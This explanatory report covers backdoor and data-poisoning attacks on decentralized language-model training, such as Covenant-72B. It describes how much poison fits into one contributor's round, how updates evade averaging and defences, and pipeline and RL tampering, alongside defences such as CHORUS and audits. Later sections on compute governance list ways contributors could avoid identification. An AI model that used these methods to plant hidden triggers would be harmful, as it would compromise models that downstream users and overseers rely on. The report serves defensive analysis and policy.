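Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured how a backdoor affected a language model's loss on ordinary text. In their network, 16 machines fine-tuned the model together, and one of them planted a backdoor that made it refuse any request containing a trigger word. In four combinations of model and dataset, the loss differed by at most 0.011 from that in a network that rejected all of the attacker's work. In two of the four, the backdoored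 model had the lower loss, probably because 70 to 85 per cent of the attacker's training data was honest and useful.

### Three ways in

A backdoor can enter the model through the shared dataset, a contributor's own data or the submitted update.

An attacker can poison the shared dataset without joining the network. Covenant-72B trained mainly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Lidin and colleagues tokenized the text in advance and stored the files online for contributors to download, so someone with access to that storage could have changed them. Contributors who receive a poisoned file train the backdoor into the model even if they follow every rule.

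A contributor can also mix poisoned texts into the assigned data. Gauntlet (Lidin et al.) makes this possible by letting contributors vary their choice of data.

Finally, a contributor can alter the update directly, without training on poisoned text during the run. This gives it more control than poisoned text would, because it can choose which parameters to change and by how much.

### The 250-document study

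Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much poisoned text an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and trained three models for each combination.

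Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Souly and colleagues wanted the model to write normally until it encountered the trigger and then produce gibberish. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training, by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

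The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their data, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest. Earlier studies had expressed the amount of poison needed as a percentage of the data, which implied that larger datasets were safer. If a fixed number of documents is enough, larger datasets are easier to poison, because they draw on more sources. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens.

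The pattern also held for other behaviours. A model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model to answer harmful requests only if they contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked.

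In this study, the models trained from scratch learned only to produce gibberish, and no experiment tested whether a backdoor from that stage would survive realistic safety training. The results therefore do not show that 250 documents could make a finished assistant dangerous. More complicated behaviour may also require more examples.

### How much poison fits into one round

A contributor to Covenant-72B processed 30 batches per round, each with 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens:

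30 × 192 × 2,048 ≈ 11.8 million tokens

The 250 documents in the study averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. They would have made up 3.6 per cent of one contributor's data in a single round, and about 0.00004 per cent of the data for the whole run. A contributor could therefore have included all of them in 20 minutes and still used 96 per cent of its computation for honest work.

This does not prove that one contributor could have planted a backdoor in Covenant-72B, because the network averaged each update with about 16 others. Suppose a backdoor requires one parameter to rise by 0.10, and the attacker pushes it up by that amount in every round while the others leave it alone. Averaging reduces the rise to about 0.006 per round, so the attacker needs 17 rounds, or about six hours. If honest training also reverses a tenth of the accumulated change each round, the increase levels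 off just below 0.06, short of the required 0.10.

Ordinary training also dilutes poison, because each poisoned document shares a batch with clean ones. Averaging may therefore protect the model less than this example suggests. But Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they packed more of them into each batch. They suspect that a model has to train on the poison for a certain number of successive steps, and a contributor has only 30 steps before the next averaging.

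Compression is another obstacle, because it may drop a small change that serves the backdoor in favour of larger, honest ones. The unsent remainder carries over to later rounds, but it shrinks by 5 per cent each round and would halve in about 14 rounds. An attacker could get around this by modifying the software to send the values that serve the backdoor.

Covenant-72B was also more than five times as large as any model in the study. But nothing limits an attacker to 250 documents, one round or one account. The comparison shows that an attacker could easily fit in enough poisoned documents to match the study, but it doesn't show how much the shared model would learn from them.

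### Getting past the average

Researchers first studied this problem in federated learning. *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2018) showed that a single participant selected for one round could plant a backdoor by training a backdoored model and enlarging its update enough to outweigh everyone else's. Covenant-72B prevents this by scaling updates to a common length, so an attacker there would need many rounds or many accounts.

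In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues used unusual inputs instead. For example, they taught an image classifier to label one airline's aeroplanes as trucks. Honest participants had hardly any pictures of these planes, so their updates did little to correct the error, and the attack got past several defences then in use. As in Fung and colleagues' test with handwritten digits, the attacker had to outweigh only the participants with relevant data, and with a secret trigger word there may be none.

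Researchers later tried to make backdoors last after the attacker had left. *Neurotoxin* (2022) concentrated the backdoor in parameters that updates from honest participants seldom change much, which roughly doubled how long it lasted.

The evidence on whether backdoors in language models survive further training is mixed. Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, but they had too few cases to find a rule. They describe earlier findings on safety training as inconclusive. One study found that a gibberish backdoor survived safety training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but the researchers had planted them after the main training.

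This can help an open network, because every honest round after an attack is clean training. A backdoor planted near the end is followed by fewer such rounds, which is a reason to check contributors most strictly then. Covenant AI also fine-tuned the finished model outside the open network, on 14.8 billion tokens. This may have weakened any backdoor, though the team did not design it as a defence.

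### Attacks on shared language-model training

Three recent experiments attacked language models during fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. One is the study by Biswas and colleagues. In another, *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, the attacker controls one stage of a pipeline. The third, *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025), studies attacks on reinforcement learning.

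| Experiment | Model size | Attacker's share | Success without a defence | Success with a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | 7–8 billion | 1 of 16 machines | 48–63% on the attacker's neighbours | At most 2.2% |
| *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* | 1 billion | 1 of 4 pipeline stages | 94% | No defence tested; over 60% after safety training |
| Blagoev and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 25% of participants | From just over 50% to almost 100%, by attack | From near zero to no improvement, by attack |

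In the pipeline experiment, the attacker held the second of four stages and never saw the text. Before the shared training began, it changed only its own stage of the public base model until the model answered harmful requests that contained a trigger. It then added this change in small portions while the pipeline was learning to answer questions about finance. The loss on held-out text hardly changed. The attack raised the share of harmful requests that the fine-tuned model answered from about 20 per cent to 94 per cent. When the attacker added the whole change at once, later safety training erased it.

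The set-up favoured the attacker. Only one machine held each stage, so no honest copies diluted the change. The attacker also knew the starting model, so it could prepare the change in advance. In training from scratch, the parameters keep changing, so a change prepared weeks earlier might no longer work.

SENTINEL may not help much against backdoors. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed it to counter attacks that interrupt training, and in tests of more than 75 attack set-ups, it caught the most harmful attacks more often than the weak ones. A backdoor that barely changes the signals for ordinary text would probably count as weak.

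In the reinforcement learning setup that Blagoev and colleagues studied, participants exchange written solutions to problems rather than updates. Each participant scores the solutions and trains its own copy of the model on them. The score depends only on the format and the final answer, so an attacker can add something to the reasoning in a correct solution, and training will reinforce the addition along with the rest. Within 40 rounds, honest participants' models included the attacker's chosen phrase in almost every answer. In a programming task, just over half of their answers came to use a code library the attacker chose.

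These behaviours appear without a trigger, so they are not strictly backdoors. But the library could be harmless during training and become malicious after release, and testing the model beforehand would not reveal this. A smaller attacker can also succeed. When each participant chose its own problems, an attack that taught the models a false sum was almost as successful with a smaller malicious share.

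Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. The first checked whether the shared model could plausibly have produced each word, which stopped the phrase and the code library but not the false sum. The second used another language model as a judge. It also stopped the phrase and the library, and honest models eventually unlearned the false sum, but the judge rejected about a quarter of good solutions. Neither defence stopped an attack that made the model's answers needlessly long.

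### Testing an update's behaviour

Biswas and colleagues had more success with a defence called CHORUS, although against only one kind of backdoor. In their network, each machine exchanges LoRA adapters (the small added matrices) with three neighbours. Without a defence, the backdoor hardly showed for about ten rounds, so an early test of the model would have been falsely reassuring. The backdoor then spread quickly, reaching 78 per cent on the worst-affected honest machine.

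CHORUS checks adapters for refusal backdoors without knowing the trigger or the attacker's refusal sentence. The receiving machine prompts a new adapter with an example in which some other unusual word leads to a refusal, then makes a different request containing the same word. An adapter with a refusal backdoor is much more likely to copy the refusal than a clean one. The machines that received the adapter compare results and reject it if most of them find too many refusals.

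CHORUS also looks for a sentence the adapter has memorised. Showing a sentence to a model normally makes the model much more likely to produce it, but has little effect if the model has already memorised it. Suppose showing a refusal sentence raises its log-probability per token by 2.0 in the receiver's own adapter but by only 0.1 in the new one. The ratio is 0.05, whereas a clean adapter's would be close to 1, so the new adapter has probably memorised the sentence.

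Biswas and colleagues tried the tests separately in one of their four settings, where each test missed 8 to 10 per cent of the attacker's adapters. Used together, the tests caught all of the attacker's adapters in all four settings and rejected at most 4.7 per cent of honest ones, but training took three to four times as long.

The main results cover only backdoors that cause refusals. The design also requires most of each machine's neighbours to be honest. With three neighbours, an attacker needs only two well-placed accounts to break that condition, which is a serious weakness where accounts are easy to create. The tests also rely on a base model that already follows instructions and imitates examples, which a model early in its training cannot do reliably.

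### What the other defences would catch

The defences from earlier sections protect the three entry points very unevenly:

| Defence | Poisoned shared dataset | Contributor's own poisoned data | Altered update |
|---|---|---|---|
| LossScore | No protection | No protection | Only if ordinary loss rises |
| Assigned-data test | No protection | None if the contributor also trains on its assigned text | None if most of the update is honest training |
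| Robust averaging | Some, if few contributors receive the poison | Limits each contributor's influence | Limits each contributor's influence |
| Exact repetition on committed data | No protection | Detects it in audited rounds | Detects it in audited rounds |
| Inspection of the finished model | Finds some types | Finds some types | Finds some types |

The assigned-data test fails to catch poison that makes up 3.6 per cent of a contributor's data, because nearly all of the training is still on the assigned text and the update will still do best on that text. If the assigned text contains the poison, the test can even favour contributors who have learned it.

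Robust averaging works best against backdoors that need large, sudden changes and is weaker against disguised updates, like Huang and colleagues' watermarked ones. Biswas and colleagues also tested AlignIns, which screens for adapters whose signs or direction differ from the rest. It rejected more than a third of honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. The test put AlignIns at a disadvantage, because it was designed for a server that receives every participant's update, and here each machine received only its neighbours' adapters.

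Repeating the training is the strongest check on individual contributors, provided the network assigns the data and honest results match exactly. Blagoev and colleagues argue that it would catch every deviation in their setting, but they did not test this. Random audits are less certain to catch an attacker. If the network audits a tenth of all rounds, it has a 10 per cent chance of catching a contributor who adds poison in one round, and an 83 per cent chance of catching one who needs 17 rounds. Averaging therefore makes audits more effective, because it forces the attacker to add poison in more rounds. *PoTS* (2025) proposes verifying training steps specifically to detect backdoors.

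Repeating the computation cannot reveal poison in the shared dataset, so someone has to filter the text before training. Random tokens are easy to filter out, but poisoned text that reads like an ordinary web page is not.

### Searching the finished model

Anyone can examine an openly published model for as long as they like, but Biswas and colleagues point out that existing detectors for language models each depend on particular conditions. One needs a collection of adapters already labelled as clean or backdoored, and another works only if the trigger leaks into text that the model writes without a prompt.

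There is also a theoretical limit on detecting backdoors by querying a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how a dishonest trainer could give any classifier a backdoor that responds only to inputs carrying a valid digital signature. As long as secure digital signatures exist, someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find such an input. Someone who can read the parameters, however, might notice the signature check.

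The paper's other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and detecting this would require solving a problem cryptographers believe is intractable. But the proof covers simple models built on random features, not large language models, and it assumes that one party controls the training. A contributor to an open network controls one update among many and starts from parameters that everyone knows. The result rules out a detector that finds every possible backdoor, but the backdoors a contributor could realistically plant may still be detectable.

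### Live runs

Lidin and colleagues report no confirmed backdoor in either of their Bittensor runs, but they concede in their account of Gauntlet that its scoring may miss some malicious behaviour. The lack of a reported case is only weak evidence that nobody tried, because a successful backdoor would not have affected the loss or benchmark scores they published.

If someone discovered a trigger in Covenant-72B, investigators could test it on the public intermediate checkpoints, using bisection to find the two consecutive ones between which the backdoor appeared. To identify the account responsible, they would also need the individual updates from that interval, which contributors kept in their own storage and may since have deleted.

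## Pseudonymous wallets and the oversight of compute

Even if investigators traced a backdoor to one account, they would have a wallet address and not a name, which makes it hard to sue or prosecute the attacker. Pseudonymity also hinders governments that want to know who is training powerful models, because most plans for overseeing AI compute depend on identifying somebody.

### What a wallet shows

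A wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys. The owner signs transactions with the private key, and everyone else sees an address derived from the public key. On Bittensor, anyone can look up when an address registered on a subnet, what scores validators gave it, how many tokens it earned and where it sent them. The blockchain does not show the owner's name or country, which chips the owner used, or whether the owner has other wallets.

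Pseudonymity makes it difficult even to count participants. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues counted contributor IDs, but an ID can change owners and one person can hold several. Counting wallet addresses instead would largely fix the first problem but not the second.

A pseudonym protects a wallet's owner less than anonymity would, because the record of the wallet's transactions is permanent. If the owner sends tokens even once to an exchange that has checked their identity, the exchange can connect their name to every transaction in that record.

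### What compute oversight assumes

Governments are interested in compute because it is easier to control than data or ideas. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which only a few companies make and which are hard to hide. Rules based on compute usually assume that a regulator can contact the developer, that the company renting out the chips knows its customers, and that someone can report how much computation the training took.

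Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, separate two kinds of training that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several sites, so a regulator still knows whom to ask. In decentralised training, a community supplies the chips and no central body coordinates them. A network entirely without a centre might leave nobody to hold accountable and nobody able to shut it down. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training protocol had gone that far. Covenant-72B's training did not either, since contributors relied on Covenant AI's software and stored data and on one validator's list of accepted updates.

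### How much computation Covenant-72B took

A common formula for the computation in a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to calculate the gradients. For Covenant-72B, this gives 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives the same figure. The formula also allows a comparison with other runs:

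| Run | Open to anyone? | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Gauntlet run | Yes | 1.2 billion | 100–200 billion | 0.7–1.4 × 10^21 |
| Pluralis-8B | Operator approved applicants | 8 billion | 532 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| INTELLECT-1 | No | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | No | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | Yes | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |

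The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10^23 training operations as an indication that a model able to generate text or images belongs in this category. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and its provider must also carry out safety evaluations and adversarial testing. Training Covenant-72B took almost five times as many operations as the lower threshold and about 1/21 as many as the higher one.

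Uncertainty about the data does not change this. If the run processed 1.23 trillion tokens, as its step count suggests, the total rises to 5.4 × 10^23. Adding the work of contributors whose updates the validator left out would raise the original estimate to roughly 6.9 × 10^23. To reach 10^25 in the same 81 days, the network would have needed about 350 contributors instead of 17, even with no loss of efficiency at the larger size.

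The uncertainty would matter for a run close to a threshold. A company that trains in its own data centre knows how many hours its chips worked, but Covenant AI could only estimate how much data contributors had processed. Open runs are easier to monitor in another respect, because anyone can count the rounds and participating accounts on the blockchain and make an independent estimate, which is rarely possible for a company's private training run.

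### Who is responsible for the model

Under the AI Act, a provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even for free. According to the Commission's guidelines, when several parties develop a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates them, although this depends on the case.

For Covenant-72B, the obvious party for a regulator to contact would have been Covenant AI, which ran the subnet, wrote the training software, prepared the data, fine-tuned the finished model and published it. The technical report also names nine authors.

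The other candidates for provider fit less well. The validator with the most stake had real control because it decided which updates entered the model, but it published nothing under its own name. A typical contributor supplied about 6 per cent of the updates in a round and could not have described the rest. Making every contributor a provider would also drive most of them away. Subnet ownership is a poor test on its own because it can change hands. The developer who rebuilt subnet 3 as Teutonic did not thereby become responsible for a model that Covenant AI had trained there.

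Covenant AI released the model under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. The AI Act exempts openly licensed models from some of the documentation duties if they pose no systemic risk. Their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The publisher of a model trained on an open network can describe the data the network assigned, but cannot be sure the summary is complete because Gauntlet also lets contributors train on other text. If a contributor used pirated books or planted a backdoor, the publisher might be held responsible and be unable to recover the cost from anyone.

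A later network could be much harder to regulate. If an anonymous programmer released the training code, token holders voted on the data, and every contributor kept a copy of the finished model, nobody would clearly fit the definition of a provider. Regulators would probably have to wait until after training and turn to the websites that host the model or the companies that build products with it.

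### Checking who rents the chips

Regulators could instead look for the contributors through the companies that rent out chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make these companies identify their largest customers, as banks already do. A cloud company would ask for proof of incorporation, the directors' names, and the home address and identification number of anyone who controls the customer or owns at least a quarter of it. Cloud companies bill by the hour, so they can work out how many operations a customer has bought without looking at its code or data.

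The checks would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested initially setting near the computation used for models such as GPT-4. According to an outside estimate that Rahman cites, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. A contributor who held one of Covenant-72B's places for the whole run would have used about 2.8 × 10^22, or 740 times less. At $4 per chip per hour, the contributor's eight B200 chips would have cost about $62,000. A threshold low enough to cover one contributor would also cover every university group or small company that spent $62,000 on chip time.

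Egan and Heim expected some customers to avoid the checks by splitting a large job among several cloud companies. Bank customers similarly split up transactions when US banks had to report those above $10,000, and Congress made the practice a crime. Cloud companies could share information to find a single buyer behind several accounts, although competition law may limit this. But contributors to an open network are usually separate buyers, so searching for a common owner would find nothing, however large the combined run became.

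*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes requiring cloud companies to refuse frontier-scale computation to anyone who has not been verified and approved. This proposal has the same gap, because each contributor's share of the computation can be far below frontier scale.

A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have covered smaller customers. According to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, US cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to set up programmes to identify customers. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* explains that these providers would have kept foreign customers' names, addresses and internet addresses, along with any cryptocurrency wallet used for payment. The wallet record could have linked a contributor's name directly to its scores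 on Bittensor, but only if the contributor paid for chips from the same wallet that received its tokens.

CDT, a digital rights group, supported the aim of preventing malicious use but objected to collecting so much data and keeping it for so long. It also argued that US law bars cloud companies from handing over some of this information without a subpoena or similar legal process. The executive order behind the rule's AI provisions ended in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

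### The 2026 rule on remote access

A narrower US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from China and certain other countries from renting advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

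Covenant-72B used roughly 160 B200s at a time. If one B200 counts as 2.3 H100s, that is about 370 H100s, or half the threshold. The entire network could therefore have run in one foreign data centre for a single Chinese company without reaching the threshold. One contributor's eight B200s would have amounted to about 2.5 per cent of the threshold.

The rule may still make it harder to rent chips anonymously. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the restricted countries, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A data centre that has to account for all its customers will probably question the small ones too. The restriction also covers computing power that reaches a company through an intermediary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's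 *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) therefore warns that suppliers may need to know their customers' customers. For an open network, this would mean asking contributors whom they are training for, and a contributor might know only the name of a subnet.

The rule's legal basis is open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to treat providing computing power as a service outside its export rules. The Bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought its existing authority was insufficient.

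### Where contributors can still be found

Pseudonymous participation creates gaps in oversight. Bittensor pays whichever wallet earned the score, even if its owner is subject to sanctions. A company that suffers losses from a backdoor cannot sue an attacker it knows only by a wallet address, and an attacker who uses a new wallet for each run leaves no obvious history. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports an even more pessimistic argument by Mueller, who regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing. He argues that governing it would require total control over distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best.

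But a contributor to Covenant-72B needed much more than a wallet, and several companies could probably help to identify one:

| What the contributor needed | Who may know the contributor | How the contributor could hide |
|---|---|---|
| At least eight B200 chips | The data centre or cloud company | Rent through a reseller, or own the chips |
| A Cloudflare storage folder | Cloudflare | Give false details or borrow an account |
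| Ordinary money to pay the bills | The exchange that buys the tokens | Sell privately or use an exchange that does not check |

The storage folder may be the easiest place for an investigator to start. Contributors had to share its location with all other participants, so the investigator would not need to trace any payments. With a court order, the investigator could ask Cloudflare who opened the account. Only one of these companies needs to have the contributor's real name. However, the investigator may need help from courts in several countries, and a name does not show what data the contributor trained on.

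Rahman calculates that a determined developer could exceed existing and proposed compute thresholds by spreading its chips over many small sites, and recommends countermeasures including chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections. That developer would be trying to hide the whole operation, whereas an open network has to tell strangers what it is training and how to join, so a regulator can learn about the run from its website. A chip registry would add little to the oversight of an open network, since it identifies the owner of the chips and not the person who rented them.

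There is no well-documented case of a regulator trying to identify contributors, so it remains unknown whether regulators could do so in practice. Egan and Heim's account of bank regulation suggests that rules alone would achieve little. US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to many more reports and to more evasion by customers.

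### The case for open participation

Supporters of open training mainly want to reduce the power of the few companies that can afford large data centres. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that networks of smaller participants could train capable models if the work can be split into parts that suit consumer hardware. Clark thinks power could shift from companies such as OpenAI and Google to a "larger federated collective" if distributed training catches up with the frontier. Kryś and colleagues add that people and institutions might let a network train on private data if the data could stay on their own computers.

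Covenant-72B only partly supports these hopes. It showed that strangers could train a large model together, but a contributor who stayed for the whole run needed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, since they can adopt any improvement in distributed training too.

Most of these arguments support letting anyone take part, which does not require pseudonyms. There are separate reasons to allow pseudonyms. Someone known to own a lot of cryptocurrency may attract thieves. A contributor may live under a government that disapproves of the project, and some people lack the documents for an identity check. A central register of contributors would put all of them at risk if it leaked. These reasons apply more strongly to an individual with a gaming computer than to a company with eight B200s, which has usually already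 given its name to several suppliers.

### Proving that an account belongs to a different person

A network could ask for proof of identity without publishing names. With an anonymous credential, it could work like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office or a bank, checks a person's documents and signs a secret number that the person has chosen, without seeing the number.
2. To open an account, the person calculates a tag by hashing the secret number together with the network's name.
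3. The person sends the network the tag and a zero-knowledge proof that it comes from a number the issuer has signed.

Each person always has the same tag on a given network, so a second account would be obvious. Their tag on another network would be different, and nobody could connect the two tags. The issuer knows who has a credential but not which account belongs to whom.

Such credentials would be especially useful for making bans last, because the network would recognise the tag of a cheater who tried to return. An issuer could also refuse people on a sanctions list, but it would need a way to cancel the credentials of anyone added later.

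Credentials would be less effective against a rich attacker, who could pay to borrow other people's. If each cost $200 to borrow, the 11 needed for a majority of Covenant-72B's 20 places would cost $2,200, about a quarter of the estimated price of renting the chips for one day. One owner can also register many companies, so the issuer would have to give credentials to the people behind a company. US financial regulators have struggled to find those people when they hide behind shell companies. Using several issuers would make the network less dependent on any one, but a person could then collect a credential from each unless the issuers compared their records.

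Credentials could also help hold contributors responsible. A contributor could encrypt its name and attach it to the account, with the key divided among five trustees so that any three could unlock the name after a court order. The public would still see only a pseudonym. But contributors would have to trust that three trustees would never conspire, give in to a government or lose their parts of the key to a hacker.

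A network that accepted only credential holders would no longer be permissionless, because an issuer could turn people away. A compromise would be to let accounts without credentials fill at most five of the network's 20 places. Anyone could still join, but an attacker who wanted a majority would need at least six credentials as well as the chips.
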